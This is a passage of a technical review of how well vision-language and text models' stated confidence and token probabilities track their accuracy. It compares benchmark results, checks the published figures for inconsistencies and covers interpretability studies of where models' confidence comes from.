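A model could give "yes" a probability of 60% and then almost always write "95%" as its confidence, because no part of the network copies the first number into the second. The two may still be related because the same network computes both from the same picture and question. The prompt can also influence the written figure. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *ConfidenceBench* that stated probabilities may partly reflect how a model follows instructions or how the request is framed. Their own prompt explains that 25 means a random guess among four options. Xuan and colleagues' basic prompts don't explain the scale and only include a sample reply at 80%.

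### Photographs from Japan

Groot and Valdenegro-Toro ran what seems to be the first test of stated confidence in vision-language models, in December 2023. They gave GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 39 private photographs from Japan, which the models could not have seen in training, and asked them to count objects or name places and foods. Some were trick questions, such as how many pieces of sushi are in a picture of sushi drawings. For seven questions, the ideal response was to decline with 0% confidence, because the birds, fish or people in the picture were nearly impossible to count.

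GPT-4V got 51.2% of the answers right with a mean confidence of 62.6%, and Gemini got 50.0% right with a mean confidence of 88.4%. Their ECEs were 0.113 and 0.384, almost the same as the gaps between their mean confidence and accuracy. Since the two models were about equally accurate, GPT-4V was better calibrated because it stated lower confidence. Some of this is due to refusals. When asked to count a flock of birds, GPT-4V declined with 0% confidence, which counts as perfectly calibrated, while Gemini said there were 100, with 80% confidence. On a picture of five octopuses, GPT-4V counted one and Gemini counted two, both with 100% confidence.

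The accuracy figures come from only about 40 questions, so their margin of error is roughly 15 percentage points. Chance could explain GPT-4V's overconfidence, but Gemini's is far too large for that.

The models' 95% intervals did worse. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro published five from each model, and none of the ten contains the right count. For the photograph with 23 lanterns, GPT-4V gave 12 to 22 and Gemini gave 15 to 19. For the octopuses, both models gave 1 to 1.

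GPT-4V's answers also changed with the format. When asked for a mean and standard deviation for the lanterns, the model gave 24 and 3, which implies a 95% interval of about 18 to 30 and includes the right count. For a photograph with 30 to 35 objects, it gave a mean of 36 and a standard deviation of 5, but when asked for an interval, it gave 99 to 121. These two answers contradict each other. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro treat the test as a proof of concept, and its six photographs are too few to show how often such contradictions occur.

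A model can also express uncertainty by declining to answer. Chen and colleagues wrote 20,968 multiple-choice questions about news from July 2024, after the models they tested had been released. LLaVA-7B answered all of them. When the prompt invited it to say that it didn't know, it declined 11,990, or 57% (the published score of 42.8% is actually the share it answered). On a sample of 1,000, the same invitation raised GPT-4o's refusals from 6% to 70% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 13% to 68%. Some of the answers may have been sensible guesses from the picture rather than failures. Chen and colleagues also sorted the MMBench questions by whether LLaVA-7B got them right ten times out of ten. With the invitation, it declined 27% of the questions it hadn't always got right and 7% of those it had. The model therefore had some information about which questions it could answer reliably, but it didn't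 use that information until prompted.

### Fourteen models on larger benchmarks

Xuan and colleagues tested 14 models on much larger sets of questions. They divided the models into instruction-tuned models (such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-VL), text reasoning models (such as OpenAI's o1), and image reasoning models, which also use images in their reasoning. The last group included only OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

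The questions came from five benchmarks. MMMU-Pro covers many academic subjects, VideoMMMU tests what a model learns from educational videos, and Visual SimpleQA asks for facts about pictures. MathVista and MathVision contain mathematical problems with figures. Xuan and colleagues calculated ECE with ten bins. These are the results on MMMU-Pro, with ten options per question and the question given as text:

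| Model | Group | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Image reasoning | 73.7% | 0.047 | 78% | 0.800 |
| o4-mini | Image reasoning | 68.7% | 0.174 | 86% | 0.790 |
| o1 | Text reasoning | 70.4% | 0.245 | 95% | 0.700 |
| Skywork-R1V2 38B | Text reasoning | 55.2% | 0.312 | 86% | 0.705 |
| Kimi-VL Thinking | Text reasoning | 45.2% | 0.433 | 89% | 0.638 |
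| GPT-4.1 | Instruction-tuned | 65.0% | 0.321 | 97% | 0.689 |
| InternVL3 78B | Instruction-tuned | 55.1% | 0.387 | 94% | 0.634 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Instruction-tuned | 53.8% | 0.392 | 93% | 0.658 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Instruction-tuned | 38.7% | 0.496 | 88% | 0.593 |
| Kimi-VL Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 38.7% | 0.492 | 88% | 0.560 |

Xuan and colleagues do not report mean confidence, but it can't exceed accuracy plus expected calibration error (ECE). The calibration curves for MathVision show that most models are overconfident across a wide range of confidence levels, so mean confidence is probably close to this limit for every model except o3.

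Accuracy varies far more across models than stated confidence does. From Qwen2.5-VL 7B to GPT-4.1, accuracy rises by 26 percentage points and confidence by about 9. Nearly every model states high confidence, so ECE mostly depends on how often the model is wrong. Across all 14 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and ECE is −0.95, where −1 would mean the two rankings are exact opposites.

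With four options instead of ten, GPT-4.1 gets 73.4% of the MMMU-Pro questions right and has an ECE of 0.231, which again puts its confidence at about 97%. Adding six wrong options makes the questions harder but doesn't seem to lower the model's confidence. The accuracy of o3 falls by a similar amount, from 80.4% with four options to 73.7% with ten, but its ECE stays low, at 0.060 and 0.047.

Groot and Valdenegro-Toro found an extreme case of the same pattern with text. On mathematical word problems, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both had a mean confidence of 99.8%, but GPT-4 was right 93% of the time and GPT-3.5 only 25%. The ECE was 0.072 for GPT-4 and 0.748 for GPT-3.5. They ask whether GPT-4 is better calibrated or just more accurate. On these problems, the difference in ECE is entirely due to accuracy, since both models stated the same mean confidence. It is not evidence that GPT-4 had a better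 sense of when it was wrong.

AUROC helps separate the two explanations because a model that gives every answer the same confidence can't raise it by getting more answers right. On MMMU-Pro, AUROC ranges from 0.534 for Qwen2-VL 7B, barely better than guessing, to 0.800 for o3. GPT-4.1 scores 0.689, so its confidence could help a user decide which answers to check first, even though the percentages it states are far too high.

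### What reasoning training changes

Xuan and colleagues base their finding that reasoning models are slightly better calibrated partly on the Instruct and Thinking versions of Kimi-VL:

| Test | Accuracy, Instruct → Thinking | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 38.7% → 45.2% | 0.492 → 0.433 | 0.560 → 0.638 |
| VideoMMMU, perception | 72.3% → 62.0% | 0.203 → 0.343 | 0.621 → 0.577 |
| VideoMMMU, comprehension | 41.7% → 55.1% | 0.488 → 0.371 | 0.626 → 0.625 |
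| VideoMMMU, adaptation | 30.7% → 32.6% | 0.571 → 0.553 | 0.531 → 0.555 |
| Visual SimpleQA | 35.3% → 39.3% | 0.421 → 0.476 | 0.710 → 0.734 |
| MathVision | 28.3% → 30.5% | 0.612 → 0.598 | 0.549 → 0.603 |

On MMMU-Pro, ECE was 0.059 lower for the Thinking model than for the Instruct model, and accuracy was 0.065 higher. If the Thinking model had stated the same confidence as the Instruct model, its higher accuracy alone would have lowered ECE slightly more than observed. The same is true of the other three tests where ECE fell. On the perception questions, accuracy fell by ten points and ECE rose by 14 points. ECE also rose on Visual SimpleQA despite higher accuracy, but Xuan and colleagues counted only attempted questions there, so the two figures may cover different answers.

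Reasoning training may have made Kimi-VL slightly better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, since AUROC rose on four of the six tests and fell clearly on only one. The results don't suggest that it made the model more cautious.

The comparison between GPT-4.1 and o1 is more favourable to reasoning. On the VideoMMMU adaptation questions, GPT-4.1 and o1 are about equally accurate, at 40.8% and 40.3%, but o1 has a lower ECE, at 0.470 compared with 0.549. On MMMU-Pro, o1's ECE is lower by 0.076. Higher accuracy explains 0.054 of that difference, and slightly lower confidence explains the remaining 0.022. However, o1 could differ from GPT-4.1 in many ways besides reasoning.

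*ConfidenceBench* offers a cleaner comparison, though only on written questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort and found ECEs of 0.078 at low, 0.067 at standard and 0.076 at high effort. These differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort but did not improve further at high effort. These results give little reason to expect that longer reasoning alone will correct stated confidence, although letting a model reason for longer is different from training it to reason.

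### Does reasoning with images improve calibration?

Xuan and colleagues' main positive claim is that reasoning with images improves calibration. In their general evaluation, o3 and o4-mini, which reason with images, had the two lowest ECEs on every benchmark, including all three parts of VideoMMMU. Accuracy cannot explain this, because on MMMU-Pro o3 is only 3.3 points more accurate than o1 but its ECE is 0.198 lower, and o4-mini is better calibrated than o1 despite being slightly less accurate. The confidence of both models also separates correct from incorrect MMMU-Pro answers better, with AUROCs of about 0.8 compared with 0.7 for o1.

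It is much less clear that the images are responsible. The group contains two models, both from one company, which has not published enough about their training to show what else changed. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. They also did not run either model with image reasoning switched off, which would have been the most direct test.

The two image reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, also differ a lot from each other. On MathVision, o3 has an ECE of 0.111, o4-mini 0.327 and o1 0.447, so o4-mini is closer to o1 than to o3. The same is true on MMMU-Pro and on the comprehension and adaptation parts of VideoMMMU, but not on the perception part. Something specific to o3 therefore seems to matter at least as much as the image reasoning ability it shares with o4-mini.

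Tests without images give mixed evidence on whether image reasoning explains o3's better calibration. On a text-only version of Visual SimpleQA, o1 has a slightly lower ECE than o3 (0.099 versus 0.117), while with images o3 has the lower ECE (0.085 versus 0.145). This fits the image-reasoning explanation. But on chess questions written as text, o3 has an ECE of 0.106 and o1 has 0.425, so o3 can be much better calibrated even without images. A broader change in how OpenAI trained o3 would explain the chess result better than image reasoning does.

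Xuan and colleagues consider the advantage especially notable on the two mathematics benchmarks, where they describe all the models as similarly accurate. But on MathVision, accuracy in their main comparison ranges from 24.9% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B to 56.0% for o3. The MathVista scores are close together, though the grading may be flawed.

All 14 models scored between 40% and 50% on MathVista. Models that differ so much on every other benchmark are unlikely to be nearly equal on this one. Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 45.5% overall, while Du and colleagues (2026) report 62.3% for the same model on MathVista's open questions alone. Both figures could be right only if the model scored below 45.5% on the closed questions, which is unlikely because closed questions are easier to guess. Different prompts may explain some of the gap, but a grader that rejects correct answers would explain both the gap and why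 even o3 scores no higher than 50%.

Such a grader would inflate ECE, as an overly strict judge does. If Qwen2.5-VL 7B were right about 62% of the time, with its stated confidence unchanged, its ECE on MathVista would be about 0.25 instead of the reported 0.418. Bad grading would also lower AUROC, and o3's falls from 0.822 on MathVision to 0.586 on MathVista. Xuan and colleagues do not describe how they graded MathVista answers, so inflated ECE is plausible but unconfirmed. The MMMU-Pro results are less likely to have this problem because all the questions are multiple-choice.

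### Frontier models in 2026

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. For newer ones, *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (Wang and Rambow, 2026) tested eight models on a picture-matching game. The model sees a grid of 12 to 18 pictures of dogs, baskets or abstract shapes and has to find the one a partner is describing. In the main experiments the partner is GPT-5.4, working from descriptions that people gave when they played the game. In one version the model gets a full description and must choose at once. In the others it can ask questions, starting from a full description, a vague one or none. It gives a confidence score out of 100 with each choice.

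Wang and Rambow found that the eight models, which included GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two sizes of Qwen3-VL, were poorly calibrated, with stated confidence often higher than accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro came within 7 percentage points of human accuracy, but GPT-5.5 was 25 points behind and Qwen3-VL 8B was 61 points behind. The game is therefore hard for most current models, and they don't lower their confidence enough to account for the difficulty.

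Here too, ECE tends to fall as accuracy rises. The rank correlation is −0.96, almost the same as the −0.95 for the older models on MMMU-Pro, although the tasks are very different. If every model stated the same high confidence, ECE would equal that confidence minus accuracy, and the correlation would be −1. Wang and Rambow considered ECE so redundant that they relied on calibration plots instead. On this evidence, newer models have a lower ECE mainly when they make fewer mistakes.

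Open-weight models also still have large calibration errors. *VL-Calibration* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.421 for Qwen3-VL models before calibration training, in experiments covering thirteen benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen2.5-VL had an ECE of 0.392 at 72 billion parameters and 0.496 at 7 billion. The benchmarks differ too much for an exact comparison, but these results show no sign of a large improvement from Qwen2.5-VL to Qwen3-VL.

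*ConfidenceBench* is more encouraging about frontier models, but it contains no images. ffrench-Constant and colleagues leave multimodal models to future work. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. They put the questions to 15 models three times each, and one human volunteer with internet access also answered them, with a minute for each. Always stating 25% and guessing at random would give a Brier score of 0.1875. These are some of the results:

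| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 |

The best models matched the volunteer's Brier score. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, but its confidence covered the whole range, and it was right more often when its confidence was higher. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stated a confidence of either about 25% or between 80% and 100% for nearly all its answers, and its Brier score was nearly twice that of guessing at random with 25% confidence. Newer models are not always better calibrated, since Flash-Lite did worse than both older Gemini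 2.5 models.

Accuracy explains less of the difference in calibration error here than in the image tests. Across the 15 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and ECE is about −0.81, but there are clear exceptions. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 has almost the same accuracy as Opus 4.6 but twice the ECE. At least for written questions, some frontier models do adjust their stated confidence to the question. The benchmark may make this easier than usual because its prompt explains the confidence scale and some of its questions are obviously unanswerable.

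Good results on text don't establish that the same models are calibrated on pictures. *ConfidenceBench* and the picture-matching game both included Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro was less accurate than people in the game. A fairer test would use the same prompt for written and visual questions of similar difficulty and report mean confidence alongside ECE, so that readers could see whether a model's stated confidence had fallen or only its accuracy had risen.

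## When stated confidence and token probabilities disagree

### Two figures for one answer

A model's stated confidence in an answer can differ considerably from the answer's token probability. In *Instinct vs. Reflection*, Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) showed a model a food-chain diagram and asked what would happen to the krill if toothed whales ate all the leopard seals. The model answered "decrease" with a token probability of 70% and a stated confidence of 44%, but the right answer is "increase". Someone who checked only answers below 50% would have caught this mistake using stated confidence but not token probability.

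A single answer can't settle which signal is better. Over many answers, the signals can differ in their level, in how they order the answers, or in both. Suppose a model gets two of four questions right:

| Answer | Token confidence | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 98% | 60% |
| Right | 96% | 40% |
| Wrong | 94% | 60% |
| Wrong | 92% | 40% |

Token confidence averages 95% although only half the answers are right, so its ECE is 0.45. But it is higher for both right answers than for either wrong one, so its AUROC is 1. Stated confidence has a better ECE, 0.10, but an AUROC of 0.5.

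### Seven models on six benchmarks

Dang and colleagues compared the two signals in five open models and two closed ones, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They used six sets of multiple-choice questions, including MMStar, whose questions are meant to be unanswerable without the picture, ConBench, which tests whether answers stay consistent, and AI2D, a set of science diagrams. Token confidence was the softmax over the option labels. For stated confidence, the model wrote a figure from 0 to 100 for every option, and the study used the figure for the option with the highest token probability. These are some of the results:

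| Model | Benchmark | ECE, token | ECE, stated | AUROC, token | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | MMBench | 0.076 | 0.060 | 0.913 | 0.697 |
| GPT-4o | MMStar | 0.284 | 0.217 | 0.740 | 0.590 |
| GPT-4o | ConBench | 0.123 | 0.084 | 0.905 | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMStar | 0.123 | 0.293 | 0.683 | 0.439 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ConBench | 0.093 | 0.387 | 0.857 | 0.359 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMMU-Pro | 0.355 | 0.477 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
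| InternVL2.5-4B | MMMU-Pro | 0.395 | 0.284 | 0.316 | 0.777 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | MMMU-Pro | 0.514 | 0.419 | 0.503 | 0.704 |

On MMBench, MMStar and ConBench, token confidence ranked answers better than stated confidence for all seven models, but it had the lower ECE in only 13 of the 21 comparisons. Stated confidence had the lower ECE in the other eight, including all six for the two GPT models. As in the four-answer example, GPT-4o's stated confidence is closer to its accuracy than its token confidence is, but less useful for finding its mistakes.

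The ranking result reverses on MMMU-Pro, where stated confidence had the higher AUROC for the three open models in the table and for MiniCPM-V-2.6, another open model. Neither signal is better on every measure and benchmark, so Dang and colleagues combine the two into one score.

### Checking the strangest results

The worst token-probability result is GPT-4o's on AI2D, with an ECE of 0.549 and an AUROC of 0.528. Dang and colleagues treat it as a sign that calibration breaks down on complex tasks. However, the five open models had ECEs between 0.04 and 0.12 on the same benchmark, and another published score suggests a measurement error.

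That score is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), roughly the average accuracy as one accepts more and more answers, starting with the most confident. A random ranking gives an AUPRC equal to the model's accuracy $A$, so the study also reports a normalised version, $N$, that is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one:

$$N = \frac{\mathrm{AUPRC} - A}{1 - A}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A = \frac{\mathrm{AUPRC} - N}{1 - N}$$

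Accuracy can therefore be calculated from the two published scores. For GPT-4o on AI2D, the scores are 0.237 and 0.037, which imply an accuracy of 21%, lower than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The same calculation gives 28% for GPT-4o-mini. But a separate table in the paper lists accuracies of 68% and 72%.

The most likely explanation is that the token-based answers were matched to the wrong options. An accuracy of 21% and an ECE of 0.549 imply a mean confidence of at most 76%. If GPT-4o actually answered 68% of the questions correctly, its mean confidence would exceed its accuracy by at most 8 points, which is unremarkable. The AI2D result is therefore poor evidence that difficult diagrams make GPT-4o's token confidence unreliable.

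The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B conflict in a similar way. Its ranking scores imply accuracies of 78% on ConBench and 88% on MMBench, but the accuracy table lists 50% and 59%. Dang and colleagues describe the model's stated confidence as severely overconfident, with an ECE of 0.376 on MMBench. If 88% of its answers were right, overconfidence could account for at most 0.12 of that error. Perhaps the accuracy table is based on the options the model wrote and the ranking scores on the options with the highest token probability, and the two often differed. In that case, the AUROC of 0.359 on ConBench may partly reflect how the model rated options it had not chosen.

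Missing figures could also push AUROC below chance, because the study assigned a confidence of 50 to any reply that didn't state one. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and states 90% confidence on all but 30 of its right answers. Scoring those 30 as 50 puts them below every wrong answer. Compared with stating 90% on every answer, AUROC falls from 0.50 to 0.31 and ECE rises from 0.10 to 0.28. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) instead drops replies without a figure, which removed 4% to 11% of replies in each test. Dropping them also introduces bias if models tend to omit the figure on hard questions.

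The MMMU-Pro reversal is uncertain for other reasons. The benchmark's standard version has ten options, but Dang and colleagues' printed prompts allow only the answers A to D, and their two MMMU-Pro examples have four options. They probably used the four-option version. With ten options and only four accepted labels, accuracy could hardly exceed 40%, but InternVL2.5-4B's ranking scores imply an accuracy of 54%.

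The accuracies on MMMU-Pro are hard to believe. GPT-4o's accuracy is 53% in the accuracy table, 37% according to its ranking scores, and about 33% on a curve of its error rate. The table also puts Phi-3.5-Vision, a much smaller model, 13 points ahead of GPT-4o. Another group would need to reproduce the reversal before anyone relied on it.

Some of the samples are also very small. The ScienceQA scores of MiniCPM-V-2.6 and InternVL2.5-4B are consistent with a set of 154 questions and one wrong answer. For example, MiniCPM's token AUROC of 0.987 is the value you get if the wrong answer has lower confidence than 151 of the 153 right ones.

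The GPT-4o results on MMBench, MMStar and ConBench are more reliable. Its two accuracy figures differ by less than four points on each benchmark, and its AUROC is 13 to 22 points higher with token probabilities than with stated confidence. The published accuracies suggest that the tests used about 300 questions from MMStar and 200 from ConBench, enough that AUROC differences of this size are unlikely to be due to chance.

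### Two small models and 100 photographs of food

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* argues that small models have internal signs of error that their stated confidence does not reflect. The study tested Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, both with about 2 billion parameters, on 100 photographs of food with four possible dishes each. It used each photograph clean and with six kinds of damage, including motion blur, glare and low light, each at three strengths, for 19 conditions and 3,800 answers in all. Token confidence was the plain average of the answer tokens' probabilities.

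Qwen2-VL's mean stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in every condition. The AUROC of its stated confidence was often about 0.5, while that of its token confidence was between 0.82 and 0.99 in all but the darkest condition. SmolVLM stated a confidence figure only once in 15 trial attempts with three different prompts. Its token confidence was less reliable than Qwen2-VL's, with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.96.

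The main weakness is that Qwen2-VL made few mistakes. It got 99 of 100 answers right on the clean photographs, so the AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.92 depend on how each signal ranked one wrong answer. The paper calls the difference statistically robust in four conditions, where the 95% intervals for the two signals don't overlap, but each of those conditions also has only one wrong answer. The intervals come from resampling the same 100 answers, so they can't show how much the result would change if the model had made a different mistake.

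Better evidence comes from three conditions with seven or eight wrong answers each:

| Condition | Wrong answers | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Severe loss of resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Moderate low light | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |

The intervals don't overlap in these conditions either, so the difference is probably real for this model and this task. It is less certain that Qwen2-VL can't state useful confidence, because the prompt included a sample reply with a confidence of 85. The paper acknowledges that the nearly constant figures may come partly from the prompt.

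One paper concludes that stated confidence and token confidence both fail when they are needed most. In severe low light, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell to 22%, but its mean stated confidence fell by only 3 points and its token confidence by 6. Neither signal separated correct answers from wrong ones well, with AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.62 respectively.

The reported accuracy is doubtful, however. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), a follow-up by the same author, reports 60% for the same model at the same level of darkness. The follow-up counted bare replies such as "Beignets" as answers, even though they ignored the requested format. If the first study marked such replies wrong, many of its supposed errors were correct answers, and the AUROCs for that condition mean little.

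### Does the disagreement shrink in larger models?

The follow-up used the same kinds of damage to compare three versions of Qwen2-VL. Two of them were compressed by quantization, which stores each of the model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16. The AUROCs are averages over the conditions:

| Version | Accuracy | Replies with a stated figure | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, 16-bit | 90.4% | 99% | 0.56 | 0.95 |
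| 2 billion, 4-bit | 88.8% | 64% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 7 billion, 4-bit | 93.5% | 100% | 0.69 | 0.98 |

Between the two compressed models, the gap between the signals grows from 0.19 in the smaller to 0.29 in the 7-billion-parameter model, and Ferdous concludes that it widens with size. But compression had damaged the smaller model's token confidence, and without compression that model's gap was 0.39. Separating the effects of size and compression would require testing a 16-bit version of the larger model. A larger model can still have the problem, however. The 7-billion-parameter model always stated a figure, but the figure's AUROC was 0.60 or lower in eight of the 19 conditions.

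ECE alone would not have shown this. The uncompressed small model nearly always stated about 90% confidence and was right about 90% of the time. Its stated confidence therefore had an ECE of 0.011, better than the 0.053 of its token confidence.

Both studies cover only easy food questions with the answer options supplied. They don't establish that token confidence would work as well for long answers or after lengthy reasoning.

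### Possible causes inside the model

Ferdous suggests that the stated confidence is a stock response learned in training, while the token probabilities come directly from the computation that produces the answer. Neither study looked inside the models to test this, though several studies of text models have.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, examined activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes at each layer. They fitted one linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state if asked only to rate its chances. If the two sets of weights are $w_a$ and $w_c$, the cosine similarity measures how far they point in the same direction:

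$$\cos(w_a, w_c) = \frac{w_a \cdot w_c}{\|w_a\|\,\|w_c\|}$$

A similarity of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. In Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity stayed below 0.04 at every layer, although both probes made useful predictions on new questions. The network therefore contained information about its likely accuracy that its stated confidence mostly didn't reflect. Miao and Ungar also shifted the activations along a confidence direction, which raised Llama-3.1-8B's mean stated confidence on math problems from 18% at the lowest setting to 86% at the highest.

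Nearly orthogonal directions are weaker evidence than they may seem, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to a right angle. Miao and Ungar also acknowledge that two probes at right angles can produce correlated predictions. More importantly, the accuracy probe does not measure token confidence. On the mathematical problems, the token probabilities had ECEs of 0.68 to 0.75, far worse than the 0.15 to 0.36 for stated confidence. The experiment helps explain why stated confidence can miss information inside the network, but not why token probabilities sometimes capture it.

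Miao and Ungar also found that the relationship between confidence and accuracy depends on the prompt. The similarity between the two directions reached +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a confidence rating, but fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. They attribute the drop to reasoning interfering with the confidence signal. However, their prompt asks for the rating first, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The request to do both tasks seems to have been enough to cause the change.

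Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the source of the high figures. They had two text models with 3 billion parameters answer factual questions and then rate their confidence in the answers. They replaced confident wrong answers with the right ones and kept the cases where this lowered the model's confidence. By comparing the runs with the wrong and right answers, they traced which parts of the network pushed the rating up. Most of the effect came from a small set of components in the middle and late layers. Removing 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high figures over low ones.

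Mostly the same components appeared for different sets of questions, which fits a general push towards high confidence. Such a push would explain why stated confidence is too high, but not why it ranks answers badly, since raising every figure equally leaves the order unchanged. Suppressing the components didn't necessarily improve the ranking. For the Llama model, the intervention with the lowest ECE (0.018) had a Brier score of 0.161, while a milder one had a higher ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146). The stronger intervention probably brought average confidence closer to the accuracy but made the individual figures less informative.

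Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, give a more favourable account of stated confidence. They found that Gemma 3 27B evaluates its answer just after writing it, before any request for a rating, and retrieves that evaluation when it states its confidence. When they moved activations from this position in a low-confidence case to a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The same kinds of intervention at the position just before the answer, which produces its first token, had no such effect.

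Token probabilities explained only 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while the activations just after the answer explained 38%. Yet token probabilities and stated confidence were about equally good at ranking answers, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.71. Two signals can therefore disagree often and both still be useful, if each captures something the other misses. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) supports this view, as it found that activations just before the answer in the same model predicted each signal better than the other signal alone did.

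These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because Gemma 3 27B is several times larger than the models in the other two experiments, and a stored evaluation could still pass through components that inflate the stated confidence. But all of this evidence comes from text, and there seems to be no equivalent test on visual questions. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) comes closest, finding that hiding a vision-language model's written reasoning barely changed its stated confidence. Researchers could repeat the Gemma 3 experiments with pictures to see whether the stored evaluation changes when the picture no longer supports the answer.

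## Harder questions and medical images

### When accuracy falls and confidence stays

Most vision-language models state high confidence regardless of their accuracy, so less accurate models have a larger gap between the two. A single model's gap can also grow when the questions get harder. If a model always states 95% confidence and its accuracy drops from 75% on one benchmark to 45% on another, its gap grows from 20 points to 50.

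Mean confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, and for most models it is probably close to the upper limit, accuracy plus ECE. The table follows that limit across four sets of questions for the stated confidence of five models in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*. Each cell gives accuracy, then the highest possible mean confidence:

| Model | VideoMMMU, perception | MMMU-Pro | MathVision | VideoMMMU, adaptation |
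|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74.9%, 97.4% | 65.0%, 97.1% | 43.0%, 96.5% | 40.8%, 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 80.0%, 96.1% | 53.8%, 93.0% | 40.8%, 98.8% | 44.3%, 88.6% |
| o1 | 72.7%, 93.1% | 70.4%, 94.9% | 51.0%, 95.7% | 40.3%, 87.3% |
| o4-mini | 72.8%, 85.3% | 68.7%, 86.1% | 52.4%, 85.1% | 39.2%, 68.5% |
| o3 | 74.6%, 81.9% | 73.7%, 78.4% | 56.0%, 67.1% | 41.7%, 50.9% |

GPT-4.1's accuracy is 34 points lower on its hardest set than on its easiest, but the limit on its confidence is less than 2 points lower. Its ECE rises from 0.225 to 0.549, almost entirely because it makes more mistakes.

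By contrast, o3's mean confidence must have fallen by at least 16 points, from at least 67.3% on the perception questions (accuracy minus ECE) to at most 50.9% on the adaptation questions. In the same study, o3 was also the only moderately well-calibrated model on a set of puzzles where even the strongest models got fewer than 10% right.

These benchmarks differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. A cleaner test would make the same question harder or easier and change nothing else.

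### Changing only the difficulty

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, ran such a test on text. Each question in their LifeEval set gives a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the actual probability. For a guess $k$ and a margin of $r$ years, it is

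$$p(k, r) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\, q_i,$$

where $S_i$ is the chance that such a person lives to age $i$ and $q_i$ is the chance that someone of that age dies before the next birthday. A wider margin makes the question easier.

With a margin of one year, the 11 models had a mean confidence of 34.2%, but their guesses had a 9.6% chance of being right. With a margin of 20 years, their mean confidence was 80.5% and their chance of being right was 92.0%. The models were 25 points overconfident on the hardest questions and 12 points underconfident on the easiest. Their confidence rose by 46 points as the questions got easier, while their chance of being right rose by 82.

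Some models adjusted their confidence to difficulty far better than others. Michael and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence grows with difficulty, on a scale where 0 means that confidence follows difficulty completely and 1 means that it hardly moves. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, GPT-4o 0.604, o3 0.189 and DeepSeek-R1 0.053. The average was 0.168 for the five reasoning models and 0.732 for the other six. Accuracy doesn't explain the difference, because all the models' guesses had similar average chances of success, between 48% and 55%. Reasoning training may explain part of it. DeepSeek built R1 and V3 on the same base model, and V3, which had no reasoning training, scored 0.782.

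LifeEval is probably an easy test of whether a model lowers its confidence on harder questions, because the question itself shows how hard it is. Answering within a one-year margin is clearly harder than answering within a 20-year one. The difficulty of a diagram or scan is rarely so obvious, so good results on LifeEval don't guarantee that a model will lower its confidence on a difficult picture.

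### The hard-easy effect in people

People show a similar pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. In 1977, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported that people answering two-option general-knowledge questions were overconfident on sets where they got less than about 75% right and underconfident on easier sets.

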